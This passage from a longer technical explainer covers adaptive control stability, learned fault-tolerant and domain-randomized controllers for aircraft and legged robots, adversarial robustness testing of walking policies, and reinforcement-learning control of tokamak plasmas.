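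Barshi and colleagues agree that the limit cycle produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. They also think switching off the MH-96 would probably have prevented it, and Adams could very likely have recovered if ground control had ended the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. A better adaptation rule might have saved the X-15-3 in its last 17 seconds, but the display would still have been faulty, the probe untested and Adams unaware that his instruments were wrong.

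### What a stability proof guarantees

The MH-96 had a reference model but no mathematical proof that its changing gains would keep the aircraft stable. Later adaptive controllers often have one. The standard method, model-reference adaptive control, is easiest to follow for a single quantity such as the roll rate x:

dx/dt = a · x + b · u

The number a describes how the roll grows or dies out by itself, b is the effectiveness of the control surface, and u is the commanded deflection. The designer knows that b is positive but does not know either value. The reference model describes the desired response to a command r, with the same time constant as the MH-96's roll model:

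dx_m/dt = 3 · (r − x_m)

The controller is u = −k · x + l · r, where k and l are adjustable gains. If k = (a + 3)/b and l = 3/b, the aircraft behaves exactly like the model. For a = −1 and b = 2, the ideal gains are k = 1 and l = 1.5. If the surface then loses 80% of its effectiveness, b falls to 0.4 and the ideal gains rise to 5 and 7.5.

The controller cannot calculate the new values, but it can measure the tracking error, e = x − x_m, and adjust the gains continuously according to an update law:

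dk/dt = γ · e · x

dl/dt = −γ · e · r

The constant γ sets how fast the controller adapts. If the aircraft is rolling to the right faster than the model, both e and x are positive, so the gain k increases and the controller opposes the roll more strongly.

To show that this process is stable, designers use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that works like stored energy. If it can never increase, the system cannot run away. For this example, with k\* and l\* as the ideal gains, a suitable choice is

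V = ½e² + (b/2γ) · [(k − k\*)² + (l − l\*)²]

In the time derivative of V, the terms that contain the unknown ideal gains cancel, leaving dV/dt = −3e². V therefore shrinks whenever the error e is nonzero, so the error and both gains stay bounded. For any bounded command, the error also goes to zero.

The gains may not reach their ideal values, and the error can be large before it shrinks. If the surface loses 80% of its effectiveness while the aircraft is following the model perfectly with the old ideal gains, the proof guarantees only that the error stays below about 4.6/√γ. Making γ 100 times larger cuts this limit to a tenth, which makes fast adaptation look attractive.

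### Fast dynamics and saturated actuators

The proof assumes that the equation for x is complete. In a real aircraft the control surface takes time to move and the structure bends, and designers usually leave such fast effects out of the model. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, by Charles Rohrs and colleagues (1985), examined a plant with a = −1 and b = 2, as above, plus an extra component that settles about 15 times as fast. Without that component the loop is stable for every positive k, but with it the loop becomes unstable once k exceeds about 17.

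The update law can push k past the stability limit of 17, even when the ideal k is 1. Suppose the command r is zero and the model is at rest. The error then equals the measured roll rate, so dk/dt = γ · x², which is never negative. A small vibration or sensor error therefore raises k for as long as it lasts. If it lasts long enough, k passes 17 and the loop becomes unstable, although the plant has not changed. Rohrs and colleagues found that commands at certain frequencies could have the same effect. Faster adaptation makes k reach the limit sooner.

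Common remedies for parameter drift are to stop adapting while the error is small, or to confine the gains to a range the designer considers safe. Dydek and colleagues add a term to the update law that pulls the parameters back when they grow too large. This limits the drift, but the designer has to know a suitable range, which is the same difficulty as choosing the uncertainty set for a fixed robust controller.

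Actuator saturation breaks another assumption, because once a control surface reaches the end of its travel, a larger command has no effect. The error remains, so the update law keeps raising the gains, and they are far too high when the surface can move again. Dydek and colleagues' controller estimates how much of the error comes from saturation and adapts only to the rest. This requires knowing the actuator's limits, and no update law can make the actuator produce more force than those limits allow.

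The proofs also usually require the plant's parameters to be constant or to change slowly, as Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*. This condition holds for a worn pump but not for an intermittent electrical fault.

### Combining adaptation with learned models and policies

Neural networks can describe effects that are hard to put into equations, while an adaptive law can adjust a few numbers quickly and with mathematical guarantees. Neural-Fly, published in 2022 by Michael O'Connell, Guanya Shi and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology, combined the two on a real drone. A network used 12 minutes of flight data to learn the patterns of aerodynamic force on the drone in different winds. During flight, the network stayed fixed and an adaptive law changed only the coefficients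 that combined these patterns. In a wind tunnel, the drone followed its path at wind speeds of up to 12.1 metres per second, with smaller errors than established adaptive controllers. The flights tested only wind disturbances, so they don't show how the method copes with a broken drone.

L1 adaptive control can be added to a policy that has already finished training. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies With L1 Adaptive Control*, used it to make a changed plant behave like the one the policy was trained on. At every step, a predictor uses the original model to calculate where the plant should be. The controller attributes any prediction error to a lumped disturbance σ, which covers wind, changed mass and weak actuators together. With a sampling interval T, a positive constant α and a prediction error x̃ (predicted minus measured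 state), the estimate is

σ̂ = −α / (e^(αT) − 1) · x̃

The controller then passes the part of σ̂ that the actuators can cancel through a low-pass filter, which removes fast changes, and subtracts the result from the policy's command. This lets the estimate update very quickly without causing violent actuator commands, which addresses part of the problem that Rohrs and colleagues found. The filter still needs careful tuning. In one hardware test, Cheng and colleagues had to reduce its bandwidth by a third to avoid large vibrations, because the policy already had a high gain.

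The method can fully cancel only matched disturbances, which enter the plant where an actuator acts, as the effect of a weak motor does. The disturbance in Doyle's example was unmatched because it also pushed a state that the actuator could not reach directly.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a Pendubot, two linked rods with a motor only at the first joint. The task is to swing both rods upright and balance them. In simulation, an ordinary policy deteriorated quickly as they changed the rods' masses and weakened the motor. A policy trained with domain randomization generally coped when the motor was at half its normal effectiveness but did much worse at 30%. With L1 control added, both policies lost little performance, even at 30%.

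They repeated the comparison on real hardware with weakened motor commands, added weights and a rubber band that pulled on the joint. The ordinary policy with L1 control failed only in the scenario with the largest changes in motor strength and weight. The randomized policy also failed there but succeeded once L1 control was added, so the two methods complement each other on this device. They tested the quadrotor only in simulation, with a policy computed by trajectory optimisation. L1 control brought the quadrotor close to its ideal path when two propellers lost up to half their effectiveness, and when its mass and inertia grew two to five times. It helped much less in horizontal wind, which is largely unmatched.

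### Stuck surfaces and faults absent from training

A stuck control surface is harder to compensate for than a weak one, since no command moves it and the other surfaces must take over. Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for a small simulated aircraft in which the rudder or one aileron could jam at up to half its full deflection. Every policy received an exact description of the fault. A standard network took this description as an extra input. In the other designs, a second network, called a hypernetwork, used the description to change the main network's internal calculations.

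The researchers tested each policy over sets of 1,000 simulated flights. With a jammed rudder, all the designs kept the aircraft stable, and the largest deviation from the path was 37 metres for the standard network and about 22 metres for the best hypernetwork designs. They then tried a fault absent from training, in which the rudder position jumped about for one to ten seconds. The standard network's worst deviation rose to 160 metres, while the best hypernetwork designs stayed below 30 metres. The results depended heavily on small design choices. One hypernetwork variant, with a setting between those of two that worked, deviated by more than 150 metres.

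These results assume that a sensor or a diagnostic program reports the surface's actual position immediately and correctly. On the X-15-3, a controller that relied on these reports would have needed trustworthy data while the electrical fault was corrupting the instruments. Marquis and Farhood suggest estimating the fault from the aircraft's recent behaviour instead, but they have not yet done flight tests.

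Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, used neither a description of the fault nor exposure to faults during training. They recorded how a trained policy moved a simulated robot without faults, then froze the policy. After a fault, a second controller compares the joints' movements with the recording and adds corrections to the policy's commands. Its update law multiplies the difference between the two by the current inputs, much as in model-reference control. The corrections grow only if the reward stays below its previous best for some time, and they fade when performance recovers.

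The table shows average scores over 30 runs for moderate faults on two standard simulated robots, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah and a humanoid. Higher scores are better. The middle column is for a policy trained with faults.

| Robot and fault | Frozen policy | Trained with faults | Frozen policy plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, weaker actuators | 3,612 | 3,093 | 7,239 |
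| HalfCheetah, stiffer joints (more damping) | 5,093 | 3,491 | 7,502 |
| HalfCheetah, more friction | 11,958 | 12,315 | 19,517 |
| Humanoid, weaker actuators | 8,168 | 11,620 | 13,981 |
| Humanoid, stiffer joints (more damping) | 10,108 | 12,597 | 15,282 |
| Humanoid, more friction | 11,099 | 14,694 | 19,825 |

The correction had the highest average of the three in every row, but individual runs varied widely. For the humanoid with weak actuators, the standard deviation was 5,624 points, almost as large as the correction's improvement over the frozen policy. A policy that estimated the fault scored higher than the correction on HalfCheetah with weak actuators or stiffer joints, but on the humanoid it scored below the frozen policy for all three faults. Fault identification learned on one set of conditions can evidently hurt performance when the estimate is wrong.

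Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that the added correction cannot exceed a fixed size. This is weaker than a proof of stability, because a small command at the wrong moment can still make a robot fall. All the faults in their study changed the robot or the ground and left the sensors intact. The controller would treat a false joint reading as a movement error and try to correct it.

Some emergencies, such as the X-15-3's spin, leave an aircraft intact but in a state its normal controller was not designed to handle. Sayyed, Konar and Sinha (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario*, trained a policy on 6,000 simulated episodes of up to 200 seconds each to recover an F-18 research aircraft from a flat spin. The policy stopped the rotation and returned the aircraft to a normal angle to the airflow. The simulation included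 the limits of the control surfaces, and it gave the policy the aircraft's true speed, angles and rotation rates, which the policy would also need in a real spin.

Adaptation can also interfere with other safety equipment. Raguse and colleagues trained a policy to set the adaptation rates, in place of a fixed update law, and paired it with a safety filter that overrides commands that would bank or pitch a simulated aircraft too far. Each override makes the aircraft depart from the reference model, and an adaptive controller adjusts its parameters to reduce that difference. When the reference model left out the overrides, the parameters grew until they reached their limits. Including the overrides solved the problem in the one flight scenario they report. The policy also receives the current and three previous observations, because a single observation seldom shows what has changed in the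 aircraft. Walking robots estimate terrain and payload from their recent motion for the same reason.

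## Legged robots trained across varied simulations

A walking robot can slip, sink or trip at any step, and a wrong response can bring it down within a second. Nobody can list every patch of ground in advance, and a diagnostic program would not have time to work out what has changed. Researchers at ETH Zurich therefore tried to make ANYmal, a four-legged robot, robust through training alone. They trained its policies in simulations whose physics varied from run to run. The robots then hiked in the Alps and explored underground courses without falling, on kinds of ground the simulations did not contain.

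### How domain randomization works

Training legged robots follows the same procedure as the tank and pendulum experiments but varies many more parameters. Before each run, a computer draws random values for the simulator's physical parameters, such as friction, mass and motor strength. The policy then controls the simulated robot until it falls or time runs out, and earns reward for moving as commanded. Many simulations usually run at once. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used this method to train a robot arm, which then pushed a real object to a target without any practice outside the simulator.

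In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained the A1, a 12 kg four-legged robot. The table shows some of the ranges they used in training and in later simulated tests.

| Quantity | Training | Simulated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.05–4.5 | 0.04–6.0 |
| Payload | 0–6 kg | 0–7 kg |
| Motor strength relative to nominal | 0.90–1.10 | 0.88–1.22 |
| Stiffness of joint control | 50–60 | 45–65 |
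| Chance of a new draw at each time step | 0.4% | 1% |

The policy acts 100 times a second, so in training the values changed every 2.5 seconds on average. Training covered 1.2 billion time steps, or about 139 days of simulated walking, and took a day on a desktop computer.

Many designers also randomize the delay between a command and the motor's response. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, a 2026 paper, adds errors to the joint and rotation readings and applies forces of 50 to 300 newtons to the robot's torso for 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

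The policy π is trained to maximise an average over draws:

J(π) = E over θ ~ p of E[ Σ γᵗ r(t) | π, θ ]

Here θ is one draw of all the parameters, p is the distribution the designer chose, and r and γ are the reward and discount as before. Worst-case training would replace the outer average with a minimum over θ. Suppose a fast gait scores 100 in 999 of every 1,000 draws and 0 in the other, where the robot falls, while a cautious gait scores 99 in every draw. The fast gait ranks higher under domain randomization because its average is 99.9, but the cautious gait ranks higher under worst-case training.

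Designers of walking robots have a practical reason to accept this. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) explains that worst-case disturbances from several sources at once can easily overpower a humanoid's motors. A monitor that allowed for all of them would identify very few states from which the robot was sure to recover.

Wide ranges have a drawback even when the objective is an average. A policy that cannot distinguish a loaded robot from an unloaded one, or ice from concrete, needs a single gait that works for all of them. To cover heavy loads and slippery floors, *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) had to let the payload of a 19 kg two-legged robot reach 20 kg and the friction coefficient fall to 0.05, and it describes such wide ranges as conservative.

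### Estimating the ground from joint movements

A robot can avoid that compromise if it can identify the conditions it is in. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) found that randomization and an accurate motor model were not enough for rough ground, so they added a two-stage method called teacher-student training.

The first network, the teacher, exists only in simulation. It receives the exact shape of the ground around each foot, the friction, the contact forces and any push on the body. With this information, it learns to walk quickly by reinforcement learning. The second network, the student, receives only what the real robot can measure or estimate from its joint sensors and an inertial sensor, including the last two seconds of readings. The student drives the simulated robot, and at every moment the teacher calculates what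 it would have done. Training then reduces the error

L = (ā − a)² + (l̄ − l)²

where ā and a are the teacher's and student's actions. The teacher compresses its information about ground and contact into a short list of numbers, l̄, and the student has to reproduce that list as l from its history. Because the student does the driving, the training data include its own mistakes and the teacher's corrections.

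This can work because the same command moves the joints differently in different conditions. A knee that meets a step stops short of its target angle, a heavy load makes the legs sag, and a wet floor makes the feet slide. Lee and colleagues checked whether the student used such clues by training another network to reconstruct the terrain from the student's internal signals. When a front foot struck a step, the reconstruction showed higher ground ahead of the robot. On the next swing, the robot lifted that foot up to 22.5 cm, compared with 12.9 cm on flat ground, a reflex nobody had programmed. In simulation, a student given two seconds of history strayed 35.5% less under a steady sideways push than one given only a single reading. A student trained without a teacher could not climb a slope or a step.

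In Rapid Motor Adaptation, one network compresses 17 numbers that describe the load, motors, friction and ground height into eight during training, and the walking policy takes these eight as an input. A separate network then learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of movement. On the real robot, the weights of all the networks stay fixed and only the estimates change, ten times a second. The method has no stability proof like those of adaptive control.

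Kumar and colleagues compared this design with others in thousands of simulated runs. It succeeded in 73.5% of them, compared with 62.4% for ordinary domain randomization and 76.2% for a policy given the true values of 17 physical properties. A policy that used direct estimates of those values succeeded in 56.5%. Different combinations of load, friction and motor strength can affect the robot's movement in the same way, so the exact values are hard to recover and unnecessary for control. The test ranges were only slightly wider than the training ranges, though conditions changed more often, and the design still failed in more than a quarter of its runs.

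In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and Jin (2021) model the simulator as a family of systems with unknown parameters, such as friction. They prove that, under mild conditions, a policy trained across this family can perform close to the best possible on the real system without any real data. Their analysis gives a theoretical reason for policies to have a memory of their history. The model does not cover events that no parameter setting can imitate.

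### Ground that the simulations did not contain

Lee and colleagues trained ANYmal only on rigid hills, steps and stairs. The real robots walked through mud, snow, moss, running water and thick vegetation, and never fell in a forest where a conventional controller failed frequently. They also climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm while carrying 10 kg, or 22.7% of the robot's weight. Training never included such a load, and the conventional controller could not climb any step with it. In the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the learned controller ran two robots through four 60-minute missions without a failure.

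This policy used no camera or laser data, so the robots could sense the ground only through contact. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) added a height map of the ground built from cameras or laser scanners, which raised the highest step the robot could reliably climb to 30.5 cm. To prepare the student for bad maps, they gave it a map with normal noise in 60% of training runs, a map shifted by large amounts in 30%, and a useless map in 10%. Part of the network learned how much of the map data to use.

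ANYmal then completed a 2.2 km mountain hike in 78 minutes without falling. People intervened only to reattach a shoe and change batteries. When the team covered its sensors, the robot still climbed up and down two steps. Four robots with this policy walked more than 1,700 m underground without a fall, and their team won the Subterranean Challenge.

The A1 was less consistent, but it handled conditions well outside its training. It crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing and carried up to 12 kg, twice the largest training load, with a high success rate. It succeeded in 90% of runs over an oily sheet and 70% of runs down the stairs of a hiking trail, although the simulations had no stairs. The indoor comparisons used only five trials per condition, which is enough to show large differences between controllers but not to estimate a failure rate.

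Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025), in *LocoFormer*, randomized the robot as well as its surroundings. They generated bodies with two or four legs, with and without wheels, and trained one policy on all of them. The policy has a memory of up to about 18 seconds, which can include earlier falls. In simulation, on ten robot models absent from training, it scored 0.96 out of 1 for progress towards a goal, compared with 0.99 for policies trained on each robot individually and 0.78 for a policy that received the robot's dimensions but had a short memory. On a real four-legged robot, the LocoFormer policy kept walking on three legs after the researchers locked a knee, a fault it had not trained on.

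Training with random variation can prepare a controller for conditions its designers did not specify, because the controller responds to effects on the body, and many causes have similar effects. Mud holds a foot back much as a step does, and wet leaves reduce friction much as ice does. A policy that has learned to respond to a wide range of slips, delays and unexpected forces may not need to recognise the cause. But some of this robustness came from the designers' foresight. Miki and colleagues deliberately simulated the map errors that soft ground and snow produce, though they did not simulate snow itself.

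These policies can fail when the robot needs to do something other than walk ahead. Lee and colleagues note that a robot with their blind policy will walk off a cliff if told to. A robot with the height map can still step off a narrow edge, because the policy treats the ground as continuing where the sensors cannot see. Miki and colleagues add that the robot cannot free a leg stuck in a narrow hole, because that takes movements very different from walking.

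### Searching for ways to topple a robot

A robot that has rarely fallen may still have weaknesses that nobody has happened to trigger. A team that included Miki and Lee looked for them systematically. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, left the walking policy unchanged and trained a second network, the adversary, to make the robot fall. At each time step, the adversary receives the robot's state and chooses small pushes, changes to the speed command, or errors in the robot's estimate of its own tilt and heading. Reinforcement learning maximises

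E[ Σ γᵗ (−alive(t) + bonus(t)) ] − λ · Π‖θᵢ‖

The alive term is 1 until the robot fails, so the adversary loses a point at every step before then. The bonus rewards the adversary when the robot tilts, shakes or overloads its motors. The last term penalises large weights θᵢ in the adversary's layers, which keeps its output smooth. Without this term, the adversary's output tends to switch between extremes, unlike real sensor errors.

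When the team gave the adversary the negative of the walking policy's reward, as many adversarial training methods do, the adversary made the robot walk badly but did not topple it. When the team used its own reward without the bonuses for tilting and shaking, the search still worked but took 650 training rounds instead of 240.

The team first tested a simple policy trained without random pushes. Four standard tests with random pushes of up to 100 newtons along each axis caused no falls in 1,000 trials. The adversary, with the same force limits, made the robot fall every time. The team also gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks, and only three succeeded. The fastest needed 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 1.38 seconds for an adversary restricted to similar information and reaction speed.

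The second target was the policy that had won the Subterranean Challenge. Shi and colleagues limited the adversary to speed commands of up to 0.5 m/s, orientation errors of up to 3 degrees and forces of up to 15 newtons on the feet. Each value could change by only a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds. The robot withstood each kind of disturbance alone but fell under any two combined. On simulated stairs, the adversary turned the robot to a vulnerable position at the edge, then made it fall.

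The team repeated the attack on a real ANYmal on flat ground, using only commands and orientation errors because they could not reproduce the forces exactly. The robot stayed up with errors of up to 2 degrees but lost its balance with errors of up to 3 degrees, and an automatic stop triggered before it hit the floor. The simulator had predicted both results.

Errors of this size occur in practice. Motion capture showed that the robot's orientation estimate was at times wrong by almost 3 degrees while the robot crossed a flat indoor floor. But ordinary errors do not change with the robot's movements in the most harmful way, so the experiment does not measure how often such falls would happen in use. A similar search also toppled a simulated robot with a conventional model-based controller, so the weakness is not limited to neural networks.

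### Why random training misses some sequences

Random draws can easily produce one strong push, but they are much less likely to produce a series of weak ones that each arrive at the right moment. If a fall required ten successive pushes, each from the right one of eight directions, independent random draws would produce that series about once in a billion attempts. Even then, the single fall would hardly change the average that training maximises. An adversary finds the series much faster because it earns a bonus for each push that tilts the robot further, so it can build the series gradually.

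Shi and colleagues tested this with a policy trained under random pushes of up to 100 newtons. It withstood stronger attacks than a policy without that training, but an adversary with the same force limit still toppled it.

Drawing simulation conditions independently can also understate how often they occur together. When a foot slips on snow, the robot loses support and its position estimate drifts at the same time. A simulation that draws friction and estimation error independently will produce this combination less often than the robot would encounter it on a winter path.

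### Retraining on the failures

Once the adversary has found a weakness, engineers can use the adversary in training. Shi and colleagues trained the Subterranean Challenge policy further, with a 5% chance that the adversary would replace the random disturbances. They kept the share low because too many falls make a policy overcautious. A new adversary failed to topple the robot under the retrained policy. The real robot withstood attacks with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees while an operator also pushed it. It also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it had quickly fallen off balance under the original policy. Retraining changed the average error in following speed commands by less than 0.01 m/s on every terrain tested.

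This result is better than that of adversarial training on the cart-pole, where a strong adversary badly harmed normal performance. The two experiments differ in several ways. Here, for example, the share of attacks was small and the policy could already walk well.

Each search tends to find only one weakness, however. In a separate experiment, the team trained a simple policy without sideways pushes. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the robot resisted those pushes, but a second adversary toppled it by pushing it to the right. The robot resisted pushes in both directions only after another round of retraining. A failed search is therefore evidence of robustness but doesn't guarantee it, because another search might succeed. Shi and colleagues also never attacked the height map, which provides 208 of the policy's inputs.

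### Results from 2025 and 2026

Few groups have followed up with searches of this kind. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) found only a few studies that generate failure cases for legged robots. Training against an adversary can also help robots handle random disturbances. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), a two-legged robot given speed commands with strong random noise succeeded in 73% of trials after adversarial training, compared with 12% without it.

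Most recent tests use stronger versions of familiar disturbances. The humanoid policies in *HANDOFF* (2026) trained with sudden velocity changes of up to 0.5 m/s in each horizontal direction and stayed upright under changes four times as large. *Booster Lab* (2026) describes a real humanoid that kept its balance when hit by a 10 kg ball released from a height of 1.3 m. These tests extend the known limits for single pushes but do not look for harmful sequences.

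A robot can also face faults similar to those it trained on. *FT-WBC* (2026) weakened joints in a legged robot with an arm during training, then locked joints completely in simulation. The robot survived an average of 91.1% of runs across six locked-joint cases. Locked calf joints were the hardest because they affect both support and foot clearance. The choice of training conditions still matters a great deal. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), a robot that had trained with varied friction but no slopes fell in some trials on an incline.

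In 1,650 simulated trials on uneven ground, the humanoid policy in *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model* (2026) completed 94.0% and fell in 2.4%. Walking succeeded at least 97% of the time in every condition, but the overall average hides a serious weakness in running over 15 cm risers, which succeeded only 30% of the time.

Larger sets of hardware trials are rare. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026), the ANYmal robot crossed a step 300 times with each training method. The new method, which anticipates unsafe states during training, reduced the share of crossings in which a shin hit the step from 25.7% to 10.7%. On stairs, the robot hit a shin in 33 of 50 trips up and down with the ordinary policy and in none with the new one. Such collisions are much more common than falls, so a few hundred trials can show a difference between two policies that both complete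 the task.

Measuring how often robots fall requires far longer tests. The humanoid in *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) walked over stairs and flat ground for four minutes without falling, but in another run it slipped on a stair edge and fell. Boston Dynamics' *starting on the right foot with reinforcement learning* reports an average of hundreds of hours between falls for an earlier, model-based controller on the company's four-legged robot Spot. The company added reinforcement learning because that controller needed a lot of onboard computing and because fixing one kind of failure could make others worse. ANYmal's four hours of competition without a failure are impressive given the ground it covered, but a robot that fell once every 20 hours on average would usually do the same.

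Some designers now train humanoids to get up after a fall as well as to stay upright. In *ReLoco* (2026), researchers kicked a standing humanoid 47 times to test recovery. It stayed on its feet after five kicks and fell after 34 with the policy still running. The other eight immediately triggered the hardware's protective system. Getting up limits the harm from a fall on grass, but not from a fall down a staircase or onto a person.

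## Tokamak plasmas, where stopping can damage the machine

A robot can get up after a fall, but a fusion plasma that drifts into the wall collapses within milliseconds and can damage the machine. Control can fail too quickly for an operator to step in. A tokamak is a ring-shaped vacuum vessel that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. A strong electric current flows through the plasma around the ring. One set of coils produces the main magnetic field, and the current twists that field into spirals that confine the particles. Another set, the poloidal field coils, shapes the plasma and keeps it in position. Researchers run a tokamak in short discharges, or shots, which typically last four to five seconds on DIII-D, a research tokamak in San Diego.

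### Vertical instability and disruptions

A vertically elongated plasma retains heat better than a round one, but the field that stretches it also makes its position unstable. Coils above and below pull on the plasma current. If the plasma rises slightly, the pull from above grows and the pull from below weakens, so the plasma rises faster. Currents induced in the metal vessel slow this motion without stopping it. Without control, a small displacement z₀ grows exponentially:

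z(t) = z₀ · e^(γt)

The growth rate γ depends on the plasma's shape and the surrounding metal. If γ were 500 per second, for example, a 1 mm displacement would grow to 5 cm in about 8 milliseconds. *A Novel Numerical Algorithms Optimization Method with Machine Learning Frameworks* (2026) reports that on EXL-50U, a compact "spherical" tokamak run by the Chinese company ENN, vertical displacements grew too fast for a shape controller that acted once a millisecond. As with Doyle's unstable plant, small errors in the loop can have large effects.

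If control fails, the plasma can abruptly lose its heat and current, an event called a disruption. If the plasma hits the wall during this event, it can put severe electromagnetic loads on the vessel. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) count 95 disruptions in 251 recent discharges, or 38%. Loss of vertical control accounted for 77% of the identified causes. They also cite a survey of JET, a large European tokamak, where better operating methods reduced the disruption rate from about 15% to below 4%.

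Switching off a tokamak's coils would let the plasma drift into the wall. The machine therefore has no safe state it can reach immediately, so a controller has to manage the plasma until its heat and current are gone.

### From separate loops to one network

On DIII-D, sensors around the vessel measure the magnetic field, and a program called rtEFIT reconstructs the plasma's boundary from their readings. It searches for the solution that best fits the measurements to the Grad–Shafranov equation, which describes the balance between plasma pressure and magnetic force. PID controllers then convert errors in the boundary into commands for 18 coils, using each error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. This loop runs 4,000 times a second. A separate loop estimates the plasma's vertical position directly from magnetic sensors and corrects it 20,000 times a second.

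*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes using a single neural network to control the plasma in TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The network received magnetic measurements and set the voltages of the coil power supplies directly, without an intermediate reconstruction step. Felici (2022) calls this the first use of reinforcement learning for feedback control on a tokamak. Controllers trained this way held several plasma shapes and kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. Training was slow because simulating a few seconds of operation took several hours, according to the Space.com article *Nuclear fusion is one step closer with new AI breakthrough*.

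Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) took the same approach on DIII-D. Their policies receive the coil currents and readings from up to 94 magnetic sensors. Every 250 microseconds, they send commands to the choppers, which set the voltage on each of the 18 shaping coils. The policies can replace both the fast vertical loop and the shape loop, but operators can leave the fast loop running.

The reward has three parts, which score the plasma's boundary, its centre and its X-point, the place where the boundary crosses itself. Each part converts the distance d from the target into a score:

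f(d) = 2 / (1 + 19^(d / 8 cm))

A perfect match scores 1, an error of 2 cm scores 0.65 and an error of 8 cm scores 0.1. The total depends mostly on the lowest of the three scores, so a well-placed centre cannot make up for a badly placed X-point.

The simulator, NSFsim, combines the Grad–Shafranov equation with models of the coil circuits, the choppers and the flow of heat through the plasma. As in domain randomization for walking robots, the team varied the conditions between training runs. For their first set of policies, the plasma's initial central temperature ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 electronvolts (roughly 12 to 58 million degrees Celsius). They also varied the plasma's impurity content and the initial coil currents, and added noise to the readings. Training one policy took less than 24 hours on 512 processor threads.

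### Heating power outside the training range

The training simulations for these first policies included no external heating, so the plasma cooled during every run. On the real machine, particle beams kept heating it. In one discharge, the policy kept the plasma's centre on target for longer than any training run, and control did not deteriorate when the team switched off the fast vertical loop. But the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall. The plasma's pressure was higher than in the reference discharge, and the policy drove 15% less total current through the coils. Another policy, trained from a reference discharge with only short 2-megawatt bursts of heating, controlled a plasma under a steady 7.5 megawatts, though with larger errors until the beams switched off.

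For a second set of policies, Subbotin and colleagues kept the temperature and density profiles constant within each training run and scaled them by a random factor of up to 4 between runs. When these policies ran on DIII-D, changes in heating power and injections of frozen fuel pellets had no visible effect on the position of the plasma's centre or X-point. They credit the constant profiles, which kept the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure steady within each run and helped the policy handle the outward shift that pressure causes. Because the team deliberately addressed this condition in training, the result is weaker evidence of robustness to conditions that designers have not identified.

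Over 11 discharges, the better-performing policy's average boundary error was mostly below 1.2 cm, although the X-point's height was typically off by about 4 cm. These figures cover only the last 100 milliseconds of each period of control, so they exclude transients. They measure distance from the target, so they do not show whether the usual controller would have done better.

Members of the same team later made that comparison in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues, 2026), running a newer policy and DIII-D's standard controller in a simulator they had not used for training. The standard controller, which engineers had tuned specifically for this operating point, had an average boundary error of 1.9 to 2.7 cm, compared with 3.4 to 4.5 cm for the policy. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux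 scheme on superconductor tokamak* reports that a learned controller followed the target shape more accurately than PID, in simulation and in experiments.

### Vertical position on EXL-50U

Xing and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to vertical stabilisation, the control task that needs the fastest response and tolerates the least error. Their policy receives the plasma's vertical position Z and sets the voltage of one coil circuit between −180 and +180 volts. The reward at each step is |Z(t−1)| − |Z(t)|, the distance the plasma has moved back towards the midplane. A training run ends if the plasma strays 5 cm.

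The simulator treats the plasma as a rigid body that interacts with currents in the coils and vessel. The team trained the policy on a reconstruction of one discharge and tested it on another, in which the target rose by 5 cm and returned. They compared the policy with a PID controller and an LQR design, then added a correction based on accumulated error to both the policy and the LQR design. The error measure in the table gives later errors more weight, and lower values are better in both columns.

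| Controller in simulation | Time-weighted error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Root-mean-square coil voltage |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 6.67 | 35.7 V |
| LQR | 96.07 | 37.7 V |
| LQR with accumulated error | 9.20 | 36.8 V |
| Policy | 14.14 | 24.4 V |
| Policy with accumulated error | 3.06 | 30.3 V |

LQR never settled at the target because its model did not match the new discharge and nothing corrected the remaining offset. Correcting for accumulated error removed the offset, as it did for the water tanks, and also cut the learned policy's error by almost four fifths. Without this correction, the learned policy was less accurate than PID but used less voltage.

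On the real machine, learned control kept the plasma stable during the test windows of more than ten discharges. For seven of them, the team compared 100 milliseconds under PID with the next 100 milliseconds under the policy. The average error was typically 1 to 5 mm for both, but the policy used less voltage in all seven. The comparison covers only 0.7 seconds of learned control, and PID always ran first. PID was also already accurate in most of these windows, so the results do not show whether the policy could stop the oscillations of about 5 cm that occur in other EXL-50U plasmas.

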